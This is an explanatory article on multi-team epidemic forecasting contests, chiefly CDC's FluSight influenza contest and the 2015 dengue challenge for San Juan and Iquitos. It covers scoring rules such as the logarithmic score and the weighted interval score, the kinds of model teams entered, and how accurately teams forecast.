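# How accurate multi-team epidemic forecasting contests have been, and why teams differ so much

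## How epidemic forecasting contests work and how they are scored

Epidemic forecasting means predicting how many people will catch an infectious disease and when, with a probability for each possible outcome. Hospitals can use forecasts to plan staff and beds, and health departments can use them to time their advice to doctors or to send out mosquito-control crews before a bad dengue season. Since 2013, public agencies, many of them in the United States, have tested forecasters through contests. They give many teams the same data and questions, then score the answers once the outcomes are known.

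The longest-running of these contests is FluSight, for influenza. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has held it every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when, according to CDC's *About Flu Forecasting*, there was too little influenza for stable forecasts. In 2015, several US agencies ran the Dengue Forecasting Project, in which 16 teams forecast dengue in Iquitos, Peru, and San Juan, Puerto Rico. *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues, 2019) explains that the field needed a contest because research groups had mostly built models on data that outsiders could not see, used different measures of success, and rarely tested a model on seasons it had not been fitted to, which can make almost any model look good.

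### Why epidemics return each year in different sizes

Mosquitoes spread the dengue viruses, so the disease needs weather that suits both the insect and the virus. Where dengue is endemic (always present), cases therefore rise and fall with the seasons, but how high they rise is much harder to predict. Johansson and colleagues report that in San Juan, a quiet season may bring hundreds of confirmed cases in total, while an epidemic may bring hundreds in a single week at its peak. Epidemics of that size come every few years.

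Immunity from earlier epidemics is probably part of the explanation. Dengue has four main types, or serotypes. Infection with one protects against the others only for a time, and the remaining antibodies can make a later infection with a different type worse. The number of people who can be infected therefore depends on which types have circulated in a city and when, and few cities have long records of that.

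Influenza comes back every winter in temperate countries and circulates all year in the tropics, and nobody has settled why. *Quantifying the transmissibility of human influenza and its seasonal variation* lists possible causes, including seasonal changes in how much people mix, humidity and vitamin D levels. *Global Influenza Seasonality* notes that the leading explanations fit temperate places, where influenza coincides with cold, dry weather, but not the tropics, where it tends to coincide with rain.

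The size of an influenza season depends partly on the virus itself. Its surface proteins keep changing (antigenic drift), so immunity to old strains protects less well against new ones. Protection also fades with time. *Antigenic drift and subtype interference shape A(H3N2) epidemic dynamics* estimates that people catch even a closely matching virus again every one to four years on average. Drift is also irregular. According to *Variation in loss of immunity shapes influenza epidemics*, the virus can go two to seven years with little change, so the share of the population susceptible to infection differs from one winter to the next.

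Evidence from Australia suggests there is little hope of predicting a winter influenza epidemic from antigenic drift and weather measured in autumn. *The impact of climate and antigenic evolution on seasonal influenza virus epidemics* covers 18,250 laboratory-confirmed infections in Australian cities over 15 years. Unusual temperature and humidity did not predict when local epidemics began, and antigenic change had no consistent effect on their size. An epidemic's start date and competition between influenza subtypes did matter, but forecasters learn little about either until the season is under way.

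### What the counts leave out

Contests score forecasts against surveillance counts, because nobody knows the true number of infections. These counts are incomplete. The dengue contest, for example, used laboratory-confirmed cases, which left out people who stayed at home, could not reach a clinic or got the wrong diagnosis.

Through the 2019–20 season, FluSight's main target was the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness (ILI), defined as fever with a cough or sore throat. The data come from a network of more than 3,500 enrolled clinics and practices, of which about 2,200 report in a given week (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019, *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*). ILI data are especially useful because they go back to 1997, but other viruses cause the same symptoms. COVID-19 made this problem much worse by adding another such virus and changing when people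 go to the doctor.

CDC therefore switched in 2021–22 to weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* that the new count covers influenza alone and includes every state, but that teams had almost no past data to learn from and hospitals did not have to report it until February 2022. The requirement lapsed for six months in 2024. Even in November 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) listed 30 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico where fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week. A further target, the share of emergency-department visits that end in an influenza diagnosis, relies on voluntary reports, according to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages*.

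Counts also change after publication as late or corrected reports arrive, which is called data revision, or backfill. Most revisions were small in the first two seasons that FluSight used the new admissions data. In 2021–22, 94% of revisions changed a state's weekly count by fewer than ten admissions, as did 83% in 2022–23.

### How a contest runs

The organisers first choose the target, which is the quantity to forecast, such as the week of the seasonal peak or the number of admissions in a given week. They also choose the places and the horizon, which is how far ahead to forecast. Then they publish past data, set a file format and announce deadlines. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes the shared software that now handles much of this work for FluSight and many other contests. Teams submit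 one file per model in each round, and each row holds one piece of a forecast, such as one point on the distribution of admissions in Texas two weeks ahead. The software checks the file against the rules before the organisers accept it.

In the 2023–24 season, FluSight forecasts were due every Wednesday. Teams could forecast hospital admissions for 53 places (the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the nation), from the week just past to three weeks ahead. In an optional second task, they gave probabilities for five categories of change, from "large decrease" to "large increase". CDC's final comparison included only models with at least 75% of the possible forecasts submitted.

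Both contests require probabilistic forecasts, which give probabilities for the possible outcomes rather than a single number. Two formats are common. In the dengue contest, the organisers divided the range of outcomes into bins, and each team spread a total probability of 1 across them. The number of cases in San Juan's peak week had 11 bins, ten of them 50 cases wide and one for 500 or more. FluSight's hospital forecasts use quantiles instead. A quantile is a value below which the outcome should fall with a stated probability, so the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles bound a 95% interval. Teams submitted 23 quantiles for each forecast in the seasons that Mathis and colleagues studied. With quantiles, the organisers don't have to guess in advance which range of outcomes the bins should cover, which is hard in a new outbreak.

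FluSight is a real-time contest, so teams submit forecasts before the outcome is known and must use the data as hospitals and clinics first report them. Lutz and colleagues explain that, in the ILI seasons, the data for week 50 came out in week 51 and teams used them to make forecasts in week 52. Because of these delays, the "one week ahead" forecast was an estimate for week 51, which had already ended. In the week of November 11, 2026, 36 groups contributed 46 forecasts. CDC's combined forecast put national admissions for the week ending November 28 between 8,300 and 34,400, a fourfold range for a date 17 days away.

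Evidence from real-time contests builds up slowly, at one season a year. Retrospective contests avoid this by asking for forecasts of past seasons. In the dengue project, teams first committed to a model by submitting forecasts for four seasons whose results they already had. They then received the data for four further seasons and had two weeks to forecast those with the same model. Since each season called for 13 forecasts, four weeks apart, teams had data from later weeks when they made the earlier forecasts, and the organisers relied on their agreement not to use it. The case counts were also final, with none of the reporting delays of a live epidemic. A model therefore probably scores somewhat better in a retrospective contest than it would in real use.

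### The kinds of model that teams enter

Mechanistic models represent how a disease spreads. The simplest divide a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and set the rates at which people move from one group to the next. More elaborate ones link many local populations by travel or simulate each person separately. Statistical models extrapolate patterns in past data without representing transmission. A time-series model, for example, predicts next week's count from counts in recent weeks and in the same weeks of earlier years, while the "method of analogs" finds past outbreaks that resemble the current one and assumes this one will continue as they did. Machine-learning models, such as random forests and neural networks, also learn from past data but make fewer assumptions about the form of the patterns. An ensemble combines several models of any kind, from one team or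 from all the teams in a contest.

These labels are imprecise, which makes any comparison between types of model imprecise too. For CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, staff sorted models by keywords in the teams' own descriptions and then consulted the teams. They labeled a model mechanistic if its description included "SEIR" or "compartment", and machine learning if it included "neural", "random forest" or "Bayesian", although many ordinary statistical models are Bayesian. A model with no mechanistic or machine-learning keyword counted as statistical, and one model could have several labels.

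### Scoring bins: the logarithmic score

A forecast can be judged by its error, the distance between the predicted number and the actual number, but error doesn't measure how sure the team was. A health officer should respond differently to a forecast of 500 cases if the team is almost certain of that number than if it expects anything from 50 to 2,000.

The logarithmic score takes confidence into account. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the bin in which the outcome fell. Over *n* forecasts, with p₁ to pₙ as those probabilities, the score is the average:

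S = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0, for a forecast that gave probability 1 to what happened. A natural baseline is the null model, which gives every bin the same probability. With 11 bins, that probability is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the null model always scores ln(1/11) = −2.40. A team that put 0.29 on the right bin scores ln(0.29) = −1.24. A team that put zero on the right bin scores minus infinity, and so does its average, however good its other forecasts are. In practice, organisers tend to set a minimum score, which was −10 in FluSight.

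One confident miss can greatly lower a team's average score, even if the team gave the right bin a probability above zero. Suppose a team gives the right bin a probability of 0.29 in three forecasts and 0.001 in a fourth. Its average score is −2.66, which is worse than the null model's, although the team beat the null model in three of the four forecasts.

The logarithmic score's severe penalties discourage teams from overstating their confidence. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. If a team thinks an outcome has a 70% chance and reports 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × ln(0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.3) = −0.61. Reporting 0.9 would lower the expected score to −0.76, and reporting certainty would lower it to minus infinity.

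Early FluSight reports exponentiate the average log score to turn it back into a probability, which they call "skill". For example, an average score of −1.24 becomes a skill of 0.29. In general usage, and in what follows, forecast skill means accuracy measured by any proper score, usually relative to a null or baseline model.

### Scoring intervals: the weighted interval score

The logarithmic score needs a probability for the exact outcome or its bin, which a list of quantiles does not provide. FluSight now uses the weighted interval score (WIS) instead, which *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) sets out. Lower scores are better, and the WIS has the same units as the target, such as hospital admissions.

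The score starts from a single interval with lower end *l* and upper end *u*. The symbol α stands for the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the interval, so α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. If the outcome is *y*, the interval score is:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which *y* falls outside the interval)

The first term is the width, so vague forecasts cost something even when they turn out right. The second term is zero if the outcome lands inside. Outside, it grows with the distance, and it grows faster for intervals that claimed more certainty. The WIS then combines *K* such intervals with the forecast median *m*:

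WIS = [½ × |y − m| + (α₁/2) × IS₁ + … + (α_K/2) × IS_K] / (K + ½)

If a forecast has no intervals, the score is the distance between the median and the outcome. FluSight's 23 quantiles give a median and 11 intervals, but one interval is enough to show how the score behaves.

Suppose two teams both forecast a median of 100 admissions, one with a 95% interval of 90–110 and the other with a 95% interval of 40–200. Here K is 1, the interval's weight is 0.05/2 = 0.025, and the divisor is 1.5. If the outcome is 150, both medians miss by 50, which adds 25 to each total. The narrow interval adds 0.025 × 20 = 0.5 for its width and 0.025 × 40 × 40 = 40 because the outcome is 40 admissions above its upper end. The wide interval contains the outcome, so it adds only 0.025 × 160 = 4 for its width.

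| Outcome | 95% interval | Distance from median | Width | Miss | Total | WIS (total ÷ 1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 90–110 | 25 | 0.5 | 40 | 65.5 | 43.7 |
| 150 | 40–200 | 25 | 4 | 0 | 29 | 19.3 |
| 102 | 90–110 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 102 | 40–200 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3.3 |

The confident team scores 2.3 points better when the outcome is close to the median, but more than 24 points worse when it is far away. The wide interval already has the better score at any outcome between 114 and 200. Unlike the logarithmic score, the WIS depends on how far off a forecast was, and its penalty for a miss is always finite.

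### Calibration and coverage

Whether the narrow interval scores better than the wide one depends on how often outcomes fall outside it. Suppose the outcome is 102 in most weeks and 150 in the rest. If 150 comes up once in 20 weeks, which is the miss rate expected of a 95% interval, the narrow team does better, averaging 3.1 against the wide team's 4.1. If it comes up once in ten weeks, twice the expected rate, the narrow team does worse, averaging 5.3 against 4.9.

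Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. The usual check for interval forecasts is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. A forecaster's 95% intervals should cover 95% of outcomes. If they cover only 70%, the forecaster was overconfident. A forecaster whose 50% intervals cover 80% of outcomes was underconfident and could have made them narrower.

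Coverage helps explain a team's score. If a team has sensible medians but a poor WIS, low coverage suggests that its intervals were too narrow. Coverage alone cannot rank teams, because any team can reach full coverage by making its intervals uselessly wide.

### Why contests compare teams with a baseline

A raw score means little without some idea of how hard the task was, because WIS rises with the counts being forecast. Mathis and colleagues report that the average WIS of Carnegie Mellon University's CMU-TimeSeries model more than tripled, from 12.5 in FluSight's 2021–22 season to 44.5 in the far larger 2022–23 season. The average for CDC's simple reference forecast rose from 17.0 to 67.7 over the same two seasons, so the Carnegie Mellon model improved slightly relative to it.

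Such a reference forecast is called a baseline model. CDC's baseline uses last week's admissions as its median forecast for each coming week, and sets the width of its intervals from past week-to-week changes. Anyone could make this forecast in minutes, so a team that cannot beat it has produced nothing more useful than the latest published number. The dengue contest used a seasonal time-series model as its baseline, and the early FluSight seasons used an average of past seasons.

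Relative WIS is a model's WIS divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. The Carnegie Mellon model scored 0.74 and 0.67 in its two seasons. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, the combined forecast of all teams had a relative WIS of 0.61, or 39% less error than the baseline.

Teams skip weeks, so a team that entered only in quiet periods could have a low WIS without forecasting better than the others. Mathis and colleagues therefore compared models two at a time, using only the forecasts that both had made, and then combined the WIS ratios. Large states can also distort the scores, since a 10% error in California involves many more admissions than a 10% error in Wyoming. For 2023–24, CDC took the logarithm of all counts before scoring, which gives errors of the same proportion roughly the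 same weight everywhere. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) did the same for all the hospital seasons up to 2024–25 in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*.

How much credit a team deserves for beating a baseline depends on the baseline. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* cautions that no baseline is obviously right for epidemics, and that the choice affects relative scores. The null model is usually the easiest to beat. For the week of the dengue peak, it gives each of 52 weeks the same probability and scores ln(1/52) = −3.95. A team that knew only which half of the year the peak falls in, and spread its probability evenly over those 26 weeks, would score −3.26, comfortably beating the null model without telling the health department anything new.

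## The 2015 dengue challenge

The Dengue Forecasting Project began on June 5, 2015, when the US government published weekly dengue counts from San Juan and Iquitos and invited anyone aged 18 or over to use them to build a forecasting model. The Departments of Health and Human Services, Defense and Commerce organised it with the White House's science office. The project grew out of a pandemic-prediction initiative that John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, launched in 2013. The White House's launch announcement, *Back to the Future* (2015), explains that major dengue epidemics overwhelm medical services, so a warning could save lives.

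The organisers chose these two cities because they could publish unusually long records for both, covering 23 seasons in San Juan and 13 in Iquitos, with cases broken down by serotype. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) added local weather data. According to the project's website, NOAA's *Dengue Forecasting*, the San Juan counts came from CDC and the Puerto Rico Department of Health. The Iquitos counts came from a US Navy medical research unit that worked with the Peruvian government, US universities and the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center (AFHSC). Access to these data was the main reward for taking part. According to *Combating dengue with infectious disease forecasting*, a 2015 press release from AFHSC, CDC and NOAA, the organisers offered finalists a meeting at the White House but no travel money. The contest had no cash prize.

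### Targets and timetable

Epidemiologists from regions where dengue is endemic helped the organisers choose three targets: the week in which cases peak, the number of cases in that week (peak incidence) and the total number of cases in the season. Because dengue seasons do not follow the calendar year, the organisers started each city's season just after the week with the fewest cases on average, around the end of April in San Juan and the start of July in Iquitos. The median peak came between weeks 22 and 23 of the season in San Juan (around the start of October) and in week 28 in Iquitos (January).

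Peak week had 52 bins, one for each week. The other two targets had 11 bins each. The organisers extended the range of these bins to about 50% above the highest number in the training data. San Juan's largest season had 6,690 cases, so the bins for its season total were 1,000 cases wide, with a last bin for more than 10,000. Iquitos's largest season had 715 cases, so its bins were 100 cases wide.

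Teams already had the results for the four training seasons (2005–06 to 2008–09), and their forecasts for those seasons were due on August 12. Forecasts for the four testing seasons (2009–10 to 2012–13) were due on September 2. Each season had 13 forecast dates, from week 0, before the season's first cases, to week 48. With three targets in two cities over eight seasons, each team submitted 624 forecasts.

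### Four of the entries

The 16 teams came from universities, research institutes and companies. All used the dengue counts and ten added local climate data, but only two used the serotype data. The models varied widely, and the supplement to the paper by Johansson and colleagues briefly describes each one.

Team N, from the University of California, San Francisco, entered one of the simplest models. The team fitted a straight line to data from past seasons, relating the number of cases up to a given week to how the season turned out, and used the line to forecast from the current season's count. The team gave extreme outcomes more probability than the line implied, but avoided outcomes that looked highly unlikely from past data.

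Team I tried to simulate the biology of dengue with two models. The first used 128 compartments to track people through infection with the four serotypes in every possible order. The second tracked mosquitoes through their life cycle. The team took starting values from published research and adjusted them with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly keeps and recombines the settings that fit best. It then ran the simulation many times with random variation to get a range of possible seasons.

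Team B, from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, based its forecasts on the votes of 300 models chosen from well over a thousand candidates (Buczak, Baugher and colleagues, 2018, *Ensemble method for dengue prediction*). Most candidates were versions of the Holt-Winters method, which projects the level, trend and seasonal pattern of past counts and gives recent weeks the most weight. Others used past stretches of weeks with similar cases and rainfall, and a few simply predicted the most common past outcome. For each forecast, the team checked the errors of identically built models at the same time of year in the previous four seasons. The 300 models with the smallest average errors voted for the values they predicted, and those with better records got more votes. Each bin's probability was its share of the votes.

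Team E, which called itself VectorBiTE, made its early-season forecasts with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a flexible curve to the data and gives a range around it. *Phenomenological forecasting of disease incidence using heteroskedastic Gaussian processes* (Johnson, Gramacy and colleagues, 2017) describes the approach; "heteroskedastic" means that the range can be wider at some points than at others. The curve depended on the week of the season, the number of cases at the end of the previous season, a regular yearly wave and an indicator of whether the season was severe. Nobody knows early on whether a season will be severe, so the team estimated the indicator from the cases seen so far. Later in the season, once it had enough past seasons to learn from, the team switched to a regression that also used temperature, vegetation and El Niño.

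### Scores in the first half of the season

The organisers ranked teams mainly on forecasts made in weeks 0 to 24 because, as Buczak and colleagues note, early forecasts are the most likely to affect decisions. In San Juan, though, about half the peaks had already happened by week 24. Each team made seven of these forecasts per season, or 28 for each target over the four testing seasons.

The table gives average logarithmic scores for those weeks, taken from the supplement by Johansson and colleagues. Higher (less negative) scores are better. The combined forecast is the plain average of the probabilities from all 16 teams and the baseline.

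| City and target | Null model | Baseline | Combined forecast | Best team | Worst team | Teams above null (of 16) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Juan, peak incidence | −2.40 | −1.43 | −1.68 | −1.23 (G, Areté) | −5.17 (M) | 4 |
| San Juan, peak week | −3.95 | −3.47 | −3.60 | −3.70 (E, VectorBiTE) | −6.45 (D) | 2 |
| San Juan, season total | −2.40 | −2.15 | −2.13 | −1.99 (J, Delphi) | −7.66 (M) | 5 |
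| Iquitos, peak incidence | −2.40 | −2.88 | −2.14 | −1.85 (B, Johns Hopkins) | −6.68 (K) | 4 |
| Iquitos, peak week | −3.95 | −2.55 | −3.10 | −2.96 (N, San Francisco) | −6.91 (K) | 9 |
| Iquitos, season total | −2.40 | −3.62 | −2.09 | −2.03 (B, Johns Hopkins) | −6.91 (K) | 2 |

Most entries did worse than the null model. Sixteen teams received six scores each, and only 26 of those 96 scores beat the null model's. Five teams never beat it, and no team beat it on more than four of the six.

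The best-scoring forecasts varied a lot in how useful they would have been to a health department. Areté, a data-analysis company, scored −1.23 on San Juan's peak incidence, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.29 on the right bin, three times the null model's 0.09. VectorBiTE had the best team score for San Juan's peak week, −3.70, but that corresponds to a probability of only 0.025 on the right week, compared with the null model's 0.019.

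No team beat the baseline on peak week in either city, although the baseline had only four or five fitted parameters. Its lead is less secure in San Juan than in Iquitos, where it is well ahead in both the main paper and one that Buczak and colleagues published almost two years earlier. The earlier paper reports a baseline score of −3.9 for San Juan's peak week, which would put the baseline behind VectorBiTE. The scores may differ because the two papers specify the baseline's seasonal cycle differently.

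Five teams won the six comparisons, and only Team B won twice. Success on one target was a weak predictor of success on the others. In Iquitos, Team B had the best scores for peak incidence and season total but the second-worst score for peak week, −6.38.

Buczak and colleagues attribute that failure mostly to the voting. Because there were 52 weekly bins and the models tended to agree, the votes for Iquitos's peak week fell in only about seven bins (14%) on average. Every other week got a probability at or near zero, so a forecast that was off by two or three weeks could score as badly as one that was off by six months. The votes for the season total, by contrast, reached 87% of the bins. The team thinks smoothing the votes across neighboring weeks would have helped. Team B was also unlucky that the organisers left 2011–12 out of Iquitos's peak-week scores because the season had three peaks,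 since it had forecast the first one well. Including that season would have raised its score to −4.9, still well below the null model.

Team I's detailed simulation beat the null model only on Iquitos's peak week, by 0.04 points, while Team N's straight lines beat it on three targets. Across the contest, purely statistical entries did better on average than those with a mechanistic part. However, Areté combined a mechanistic model of infection in people and mosquitoes with a machine-learning method and beat the null model on four targets.

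### Outcomes that teams had ruled out

Nine of the 16 teams gave zero probability to at least one outcome that then happened. To keep the average scores finite, the organisers changed those zeros to 0.001, which scores −6.91.

Team K averaged −6.91 on both peak week and season total in Iquitos, the score a team gets if it rules out the true outcome every time. Its model was a regression on four weather variables, including humidity and rainfall, and did not use recent dengue counts. Even the baseline ruled out a season total that later occurred in Iquitos, which helps explain its poor score of −3.62 there.

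The organisers replaced only probabilities of exactly zero, so a team could score worse by giving the right bin a tiny probability than by giving it none. Team M's score of −7.66 on San Juan's season total implies a typical probability of about 0.0005 on the right bin, and it would have scored better by giving that bin zero. Team M was also the only team that never updated its forecasts during a season, so its forecast for week 24 did not use the cases reported since week 0. It still had the second-best team score for the timing of the peak in Iquitos (−2.98), presumably because teams needed to know little beyond the usual seasonal pattern.

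Across the contest, teams with better calibration generally had better scores.

### The combined forecast

The combined forecast was the only one to beat the null model on all six targets in the testing seasons, although two teams had also done so in the training seasons. On every target, it outscored at least 12 of the 16 teams whose forecasts it combined. Averaging also protected it from the worst penalties, because an average could give an outcome zero probability only if all 16 teams and the baseline did.

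But its advantage over the null model was often small. On three of the six targets (San Juan's season total and both case counts in Iquitos), it typically gave the right bin a probability of about 0.12, compared with 0.09 for the null model. A health department could have trusted it more than almost any single team's forecasts, but would have learned little from it in the first half of a season about how bad the season would be.

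### Which seasons were hardest to forecast

Johansson and colleagues ran a regression on data from all eight seasons to estimate how much the date of a forecast and the features of a season affected scores. Scores rose by 0.043 for each week into the season, or about one point between week 0 and week 24. A one-point increase means that a forecast gave 2.7 times as much probability to the correct bin.

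Some of that improvement comes from simple arithmetic. If a city has reported 1,100 cases by week 40, its season total can't be lower than that and is very unlikely to exceed 10,000. The peak is harder to identify because weekly counts fluctuate, so a health department may not know for some time whether the worst is over. A model that forecasts well in the middle of the season can help the department judge this, even if its early forecasts weren't useful.

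Forecasts scored worse in seasons with large epidemics. For each standard deviation by which a season's peak exceeded the city's norm, the average score fell by 0.43, meaning that forecasts gave the correct bin about a third less probability. Johansson and colleagues note in their published abstract that forecasts would be most valuable in these seasons. Most seasons are quiet, so models have few past examples of a very large one. The bins probably added to the difference, because every San Juan season with fewer than 1,000 cases fell in the same bin, while a large epidemic could fall in any of several higher ones.

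The hardest season to forecast in San Juan was 2012–13, when the average score was 1.49 points lower than in 2005–06. That corresponds to putting less than a quarter as much probability on the correct bin. Even at week 24, forecasts for the 2012–13 peak ranged from one of the lowest on record to one of the highest. Some teams put all their probability on a single bin, while others gave 95% intervals that covered the full range of values recorded in the city.

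Scores also fell by 0.048 for each week that the peak came after the city's usual date. Johansson and colleagues suggest that late seasons may be inherently harder to forecast, that any unusual timing may be harder, or that teams may have made more of their forecasts before the peak when it came late, when they knew less.

San Juan's 2009–10 dengue season was late and had two peaks, the later one higher by a single case. Buczak and colleagues report that their model identified the earlier peak as the highest and did not switch to the later one before the year ended. Under the contest's rules this was a complete miss, though a hospital that had prepared for the earlier peak would have been ready for an equally busy week.

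The regression's margins of error for all these effects are probably too narrow, because it treated each of several thousand forecasts as separate evidence when they covered only 16 epidemics, eight in each city. The direction of the effects is more believable than their exact size.

Scores were also higher in San Juan than in Iquitos, by 0.65 points after the same adjustments. Anna Buczak, who led Team B, said in a press release from Johns Hopkins APL that the Iquitos record was much shorter and noisier. To forecast the testing seasons, teams could train on 19 earlier seasons in San Juan but only nine in Iquitos. All four serotypes had circulated in San Juan for decades, while dengue had arrived more recently in Iquitos, where one serotype had replaced another. The contest covered only two cities, so its results cannot separate the effect of a longer record from the effect of a more settled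 disease.

Forecasts of peak week scored lower than forecasts of the other targets, probably because the contest divided peak week into 52 bins and the other targets into 11. Spreading the same total probability over more bins leaves less for each one, and in the regression the number of bins accounted for the difference in scores.

### How far the results apply

The challenge tested forecasts in only two cities over four seasons, a small sample of the places where dengue is endemic and of how seasons can vary in either city. *Ensemble approaches for short-term dengue fever forecasts* (2025) tests combined forecasts in more than 180 locations, including Iquitos and San Juan, but it forecasts cases one to three months ahead, not for a whole season.

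The challenge used final case counts rather than real-time ones, and the San Juan counts were partly estimates. When laboratories there had too many specimens to test, the organisers assumed that the untested ones would have been positive at the same rate as the tested ones. Buczak and colleagues suggest that an error in this assumption could have affected the San Juan scores. Such an error would matter most in large epidemics, when laboratories fall furthest behind.

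The low early-season scores suggest that few teams, if any, broke their agreement not to use data from later weeks. A team that had looked up the peak week would not have given it a probability of 0.02.

The contest did not lead to routine forecasting in either city's health service. *The dengue forecasting challenge* (2019), from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which led two of the teams, calls it a pilot project and suggests that forecasts from mid-season onward could already help to mobilise emergency resources. Very few dengue forecasting systems have had their forecasts checked in real use, according to *Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* (Campbell, Colón-González and colleagues, 2026). That paper evaluates a system that Vietnam has run in all 63 of its provinces since June 2019.

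## FluSight's record, 2013 to 2026

Unlike the dengue challenge, FluSight produces forecasts that a health agency regularly uses. Lutz and colleagues report that CDC uses them in weekly summaries for its leaders and in public messages about the timing of the influenza season. FluSight has also run through early, late, moderate and severe seasons, so its results are better evidence than the dengue results of how accurate forecasts are in unusual epidemics.

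CDC launched FluSight because the influenza forecasts of the early 2010s were of little use during the season. Rebecca Borchering of CDC described the problem at a workshop summarised in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*. Many models existed, but most groups published their results months or years later, and they forecast different quantities and measured accuracy in different ways. CDC hoped a contest would improve the methods, encourage teams to try new data and build a community of forecasters who worked with the agency.

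In 2021–22, CDC switched the target from ILI to hospital admissions and the score from a version of the logarithmic score to the WIS. Because both changed together, the scores alone can't show whether forecasts are better now than ten years ago.

### Targets in the ILI seasons

In the first season, nine teams submitted 13 sets of forecasts. They forecast the weeks in which the season would start and peak, the height of the peak (peak intensity) and the length of the season. From 2014–15, CDC replaced season length with the percentage of doctor visits for ILI one to four weeks ahead. Teams made these forecasts for the whole country and for ten federal health regions. CDC added a contest for individual states in 2017–18.

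Some people see a doctor with fever and a cough at any time of year, so CDC had to define when the season started. It set a threshold equal to the average ILI percentage outside the influenza season over the previous three years, plus two standard deviations. The season started in the first week that ILI reached this threshold, if ILI then stayed above it for at least two more weeks.

Reporting delays shortened the forecast horizons, so a "four weeks ahead" forecast reached only two weeks into the future.

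CDC scored only the weeks in which a forecast could still be useful. For example, it stopped scoring forecasts of the season's start six weeks after the season started. It also gave teams credit for the probability they put on values close to the outcome. The skill figures from these seasons are therefore higher than they would have been under the strict logarithmic score.

### Results from 2013–14 to 2019–20

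CDC judged the 2013–14 forecasts qualitatively and placed Columbia University first. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University had the highest overall skill in every season from 2014–15 to 2017–18.

The table shows the best skill any entry achieved on each target, as reported by Lutz and colleagues. A skill of 0.60 means the entry typically gave a probability of 0.60 to the range around the true outcome. Only the last three seasons can be compared with one another, because CDC revised the scoring rule after 2014–15.

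| Season | Teams | Sets of forecasts | Season start | Peak week | Peak intensity | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014–15 | 5 | 7 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 2015–16 | 11 | 14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 2016–17 | 21 | 28 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
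| 2017–18 | 22 | 29 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The easiest targets to forecast changed from one season to the next. In 2015–16, the best forecasts of the peak's height were good, but the best forecasts of its timing gave the right weeks a probability of only 0.20. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* also found that the season's 14 models, from 11 teams, had the most skill for the peak's height and the short-term targets, and generally low skill for the start of the season and the peak week. In the next two seasons, the best forecasts of timing had more skill than the best forecasts of the peak's height. A health department therefore could not have used one season's scores to decide which forecasts to trust in the next.

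The best short-term scores also fell over the last three seasons, although the number of entries doubled. With more entries, the best score should have risen, if only by luck, so the later seasons were probably harder to forecast. That fits 2017–18, which had one of the largest influenza outbreaks in 15 years, according to *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*. That season, the best "four weeks ahead" entry, which forecast a date two weeks away, typically gave a probability of about one in four to the range around the outcome.

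In 2015–16, a simple average of all the submitted forecasts beat the historical average, which was CDC's baseline for these years. The broadest comparison, *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting in the United States* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019), covers 22 models and seven seasons, from 2010–11 to 2016–17. More than half of the models consistently beat the historical average at forecasting influenza-like illness (ILI) one, two and three weeks ahead, and at forecasting the timing and height of the peak. This finding does not cover forecasts of the start of the season or of ILI four weeks ahead.

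This is a much better result than in the dengue contest, where most scores were worse than the null model's, partly because the short-term influenza targets were easier. A team that knows last week's ILI percentage already knows a lot about this week's, whereas the dengue teams had to forecast a whole season. The comparison may also make the influenza models look somewhat better than they were, because three of its seven seasons came before FluSight began, so teams must have forecast at least those after the fact.

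Combined forecasts did well from the start. In 2017–18, four teams pooled 21 of their models into one forecast, which came second overall and beat CDC's simple average of all entries. Hines and colleagues studied ten seasons between 2014–15 and 2024–25 and found that CDC's combined forecast ranked among the top forecasts in every one. They also found that statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models in the ILI seasons, but not after the target changed.

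### How hospital admissions changed the task

When COVID-19 made ILI unreliable as a measure of influenza, CDC turned to a federal data system created during the pandemic. Hospitals reported their influenza admissions to it every day, and the system published each day's count soon afterwards, so forecasters no longer had to estimate weeks that had already passed. In autumn 2022, forecasts were due on Mondays and "one week ahead" meant the week that had just begun, so "four weeks ahead" reached nearly four weeks into the future, about twice as far as in the ILI seasons. CDC has since relabeled the same four weeks as the current week and one, two and three weeks ahead.

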